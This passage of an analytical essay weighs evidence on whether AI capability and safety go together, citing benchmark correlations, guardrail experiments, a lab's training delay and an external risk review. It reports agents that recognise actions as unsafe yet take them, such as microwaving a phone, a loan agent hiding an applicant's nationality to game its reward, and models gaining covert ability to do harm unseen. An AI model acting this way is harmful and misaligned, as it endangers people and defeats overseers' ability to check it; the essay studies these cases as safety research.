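| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
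| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A laboratory could improve its scores on these by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. It can be hard to separate safety benchmarks from capability benchmarks. Researchers have used GPQA, a science test, to study how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do, and Huang and colleagues used it to measure the reasoning ability that models lost in safety training. GPQA scores had a correlation of 0.78 with capability.

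The other benchmarks suggest that greater capability doesn't make a model safer in general. More capable models knew more about ethics and made fewer factual mistakes, but they were also more sycophantic, did worse on the MACHIAVELLI games, and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues conclude that AI "does not necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable".

These models are now old, but in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) also found no consistent link. They tested models released in 2024 and 2025 and later added others to some of the comparisons. They measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

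| Outcome | Correlation in the original group | Correlation in the larger group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 | not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

The original groups contained 20 or 21 models and the larger ones 40 or 41, so the safety correlations are uncertain, and the changes between groups could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues had tested only seven models, two safety benchmarks appeared to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models.

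Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. This suggests that capability alone doesn't determine how safely a model behaves, though it doesn't prove that the companies' safety work caused the difference.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, gives some support for the view that more capable models are safer. Models that were better at following instructions generally acted more safely, especially among commercial models. But the paper suggests that safety training is part of the reason, and its safety rate excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. By contrast, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks in which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. It also describes agents that recognised an action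 as unsafe and took it anyway.

### Useful skills and harmful requests

Comparing different models mixes the effects of capability with those of each company's safety training. A cleaner test is to make one model more capable and change nothing else. In November 2026, Zhang, Shen and colleagues did this in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* by giving agents "skills", which are written instructions for planning tasks, using tools and recovering from errors. The skills came from successful runs on harmless tasks and contained no harmful instructions.

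The tests covered five models on three benchmarks, for household robots, online services and computer use. On harmless requests, the skills raised the share of tasks completed by an average of 10.3 percentage points. On harmful requests, they raised the share of runs with an unsafe action by the same amount, from about 43% to 53%. In one example, an agent without the skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. With the skills, it recognised the danger but still put the phone in the microwave and turned the microwave on.

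The extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. The rate of unsafe actions was 43.4% with randomly chosen skills, almost the same as with none, and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. Only skills that matched the request raised it, to 53.4%. In tests on one model, removing the step-by-step procedures from these skills also lowered the rate on all three benchmarks. The agents seem to have become both more useful and more dangerous because they had better instructions for doing what someone asked.

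Zhang and colleagues refined the skills over 100 rounds on two of the benchmarks, keeping changes that helped with harmless tasks. Completion rose by another 9.6 points and unsafe actions by another 4.9. This is direct evidence against the idea that making an agent more capable automatically makes it safer. The unsafe actions all came in response to harmful requests, so the study doesn't show that skills make an agent more dangerous to a user with harmless intentions.

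Zhang and colleagues then gave Qwen3-30B a guardrail that ended a run when it classified an action as unsafe. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmless tasks completed, and the second is the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action.

| Benchmark | Model alone | With guardrail | With skills | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks | 62.2 / 71.3 | 62.2 / 38.7 | 70.3 / 86.7 | 67.6 / 44.0 |
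| AgentHarm | 69.2 / 22.8 | 58.8 / 6.9 | 79.0 / 30.7 | 71.9 / 6.9 |
| LPS-Bench | 50.8 / 53.8 | 50.8 / 16.9 | 60.0 / 66.2 | 52.3 / 20.0 |

The agent with both additions was safer and more capable than the original on all three benchmarks, though on LPS-Bench it completed only one more task out of 65. These gains don't show that safety and capability go together, because they came from different additions. The other columns show that the skills made the agent more capable but less safe, while adding the guardrail improved safety and lowered completion by 2.7 to 7.7 points compared with skills alone. Developers would therefore complete more tasks by leaving out the guardrail.

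### The measures that cost something

If a safety measure improves a product, a company has a commercial reason to adopt it, so the disagreements are mostly about measures that don't improve the product. Suppose that 60 of 100 measures improve performance and 40 reduce it. Once companies have adopted the 60, every measure still in dispute reduces performance, and the success of the others doesn't make that loss any smaller. One reader of the negative-tax essay similarly wrote that if 90% of alignment methods paid for themselves and 10% didn't, there would still be an alignment tax.

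This argument assumes that companies know which safety measures improve performance. They may not, and research that identified more of these would leave fewer measures in dispute. That is a good reason to look for them, as AE Studio recommends, but not to assume that the remaining measures won't reduce performance.

Anthropic's recent decision to delay a model is an example of a safety measure that slows a developer down. In November 2026, its chief executive announced in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. He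 calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The experiments on filters and guardrails would not detect this kind of loss. A model trained in January can score as well as one trained in November, so comparing the finished models would show no drop in performance. But the company loses time, and perhaps customers and influence. The delay also shows that a company can choose to accept such losses for safety, so competition doesn't rule out every measure with a positive tax.

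People disagree about how much delay safety requires. Amodei argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, and opposes stopping AI development altogether. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably require international agreement. If Lifland is right, the delay would far outweigh any performance gained from a more efficient filter or better training examples.

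### Less waste to save

Many of the largest gains came from agents that were wasting most of their effort, like the random agent in the ten-step corridor. Suppose a trained agent there advances 98% of the time, waits 1% of the time and makes a fatal mistake 1% of the time. It already succeeds in 90% of episodes, so a safety filter can add at most 10 percentage points. If the filter also wrongly ended the run at one position in 100, the whole gain would disappear.

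Competence depends on the task, though. In a corridor of 100 positions, the same agent would succeed only 36% of the time, and a perfect filter would help a great deal. As developers give agents longer and harder jobs, constraints may again have many serious mistakes to prevent. A constraint's benefit depends on how often the agent fails in ways the constraint can catch, and general capability alone doesn't determine that.

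When an agent comes close to the best score available to it, the limit on that score matters more than how far the agent falls short of it. *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* suggests that for almost any goal and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent could achieve more of it unsafely. This goes further than the earlier argument about sets of policies, which allows the best safe policy to be the best policy overall, as it may have been in two of the CRAX environments. The suggestion is plausible for open-ended goals such as making money, but less so for a task like tidying a room, where breaking things is already a kind of failure.

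### Accidents and conflicting goals

Most of the constraints that raised task performance prevented accidents. A robot that crashes can't finish its job, so a filter that prevents crashes also helps the robot reach its goal. But if lying to customers would increase an agent's sales, a rule against lying conflicts with the agent's goal, and a more capable agent may be better at finding ways around the rule.

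The experiments with flawed rewards come closest to this situation, because their limits worked by restraining the agent's pursuit of the reward it was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues' loan agent, which learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its wording, was a small example of the problem that worries many safety researchers. A filter that keeps a car from hitting a wall doesn't face that problem, because the car isn't searching for gaps in the filter.

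Current safety still seems to depend partly on what models can't do. In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

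That protection would weaken as the models improved. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being caught. It also lists as a limitation that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If the risk is low because models can't yet hide what they do, making them more capable could raise it unless alignment and safeguards improve as well.

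The review is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's own report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed parts of the text, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.
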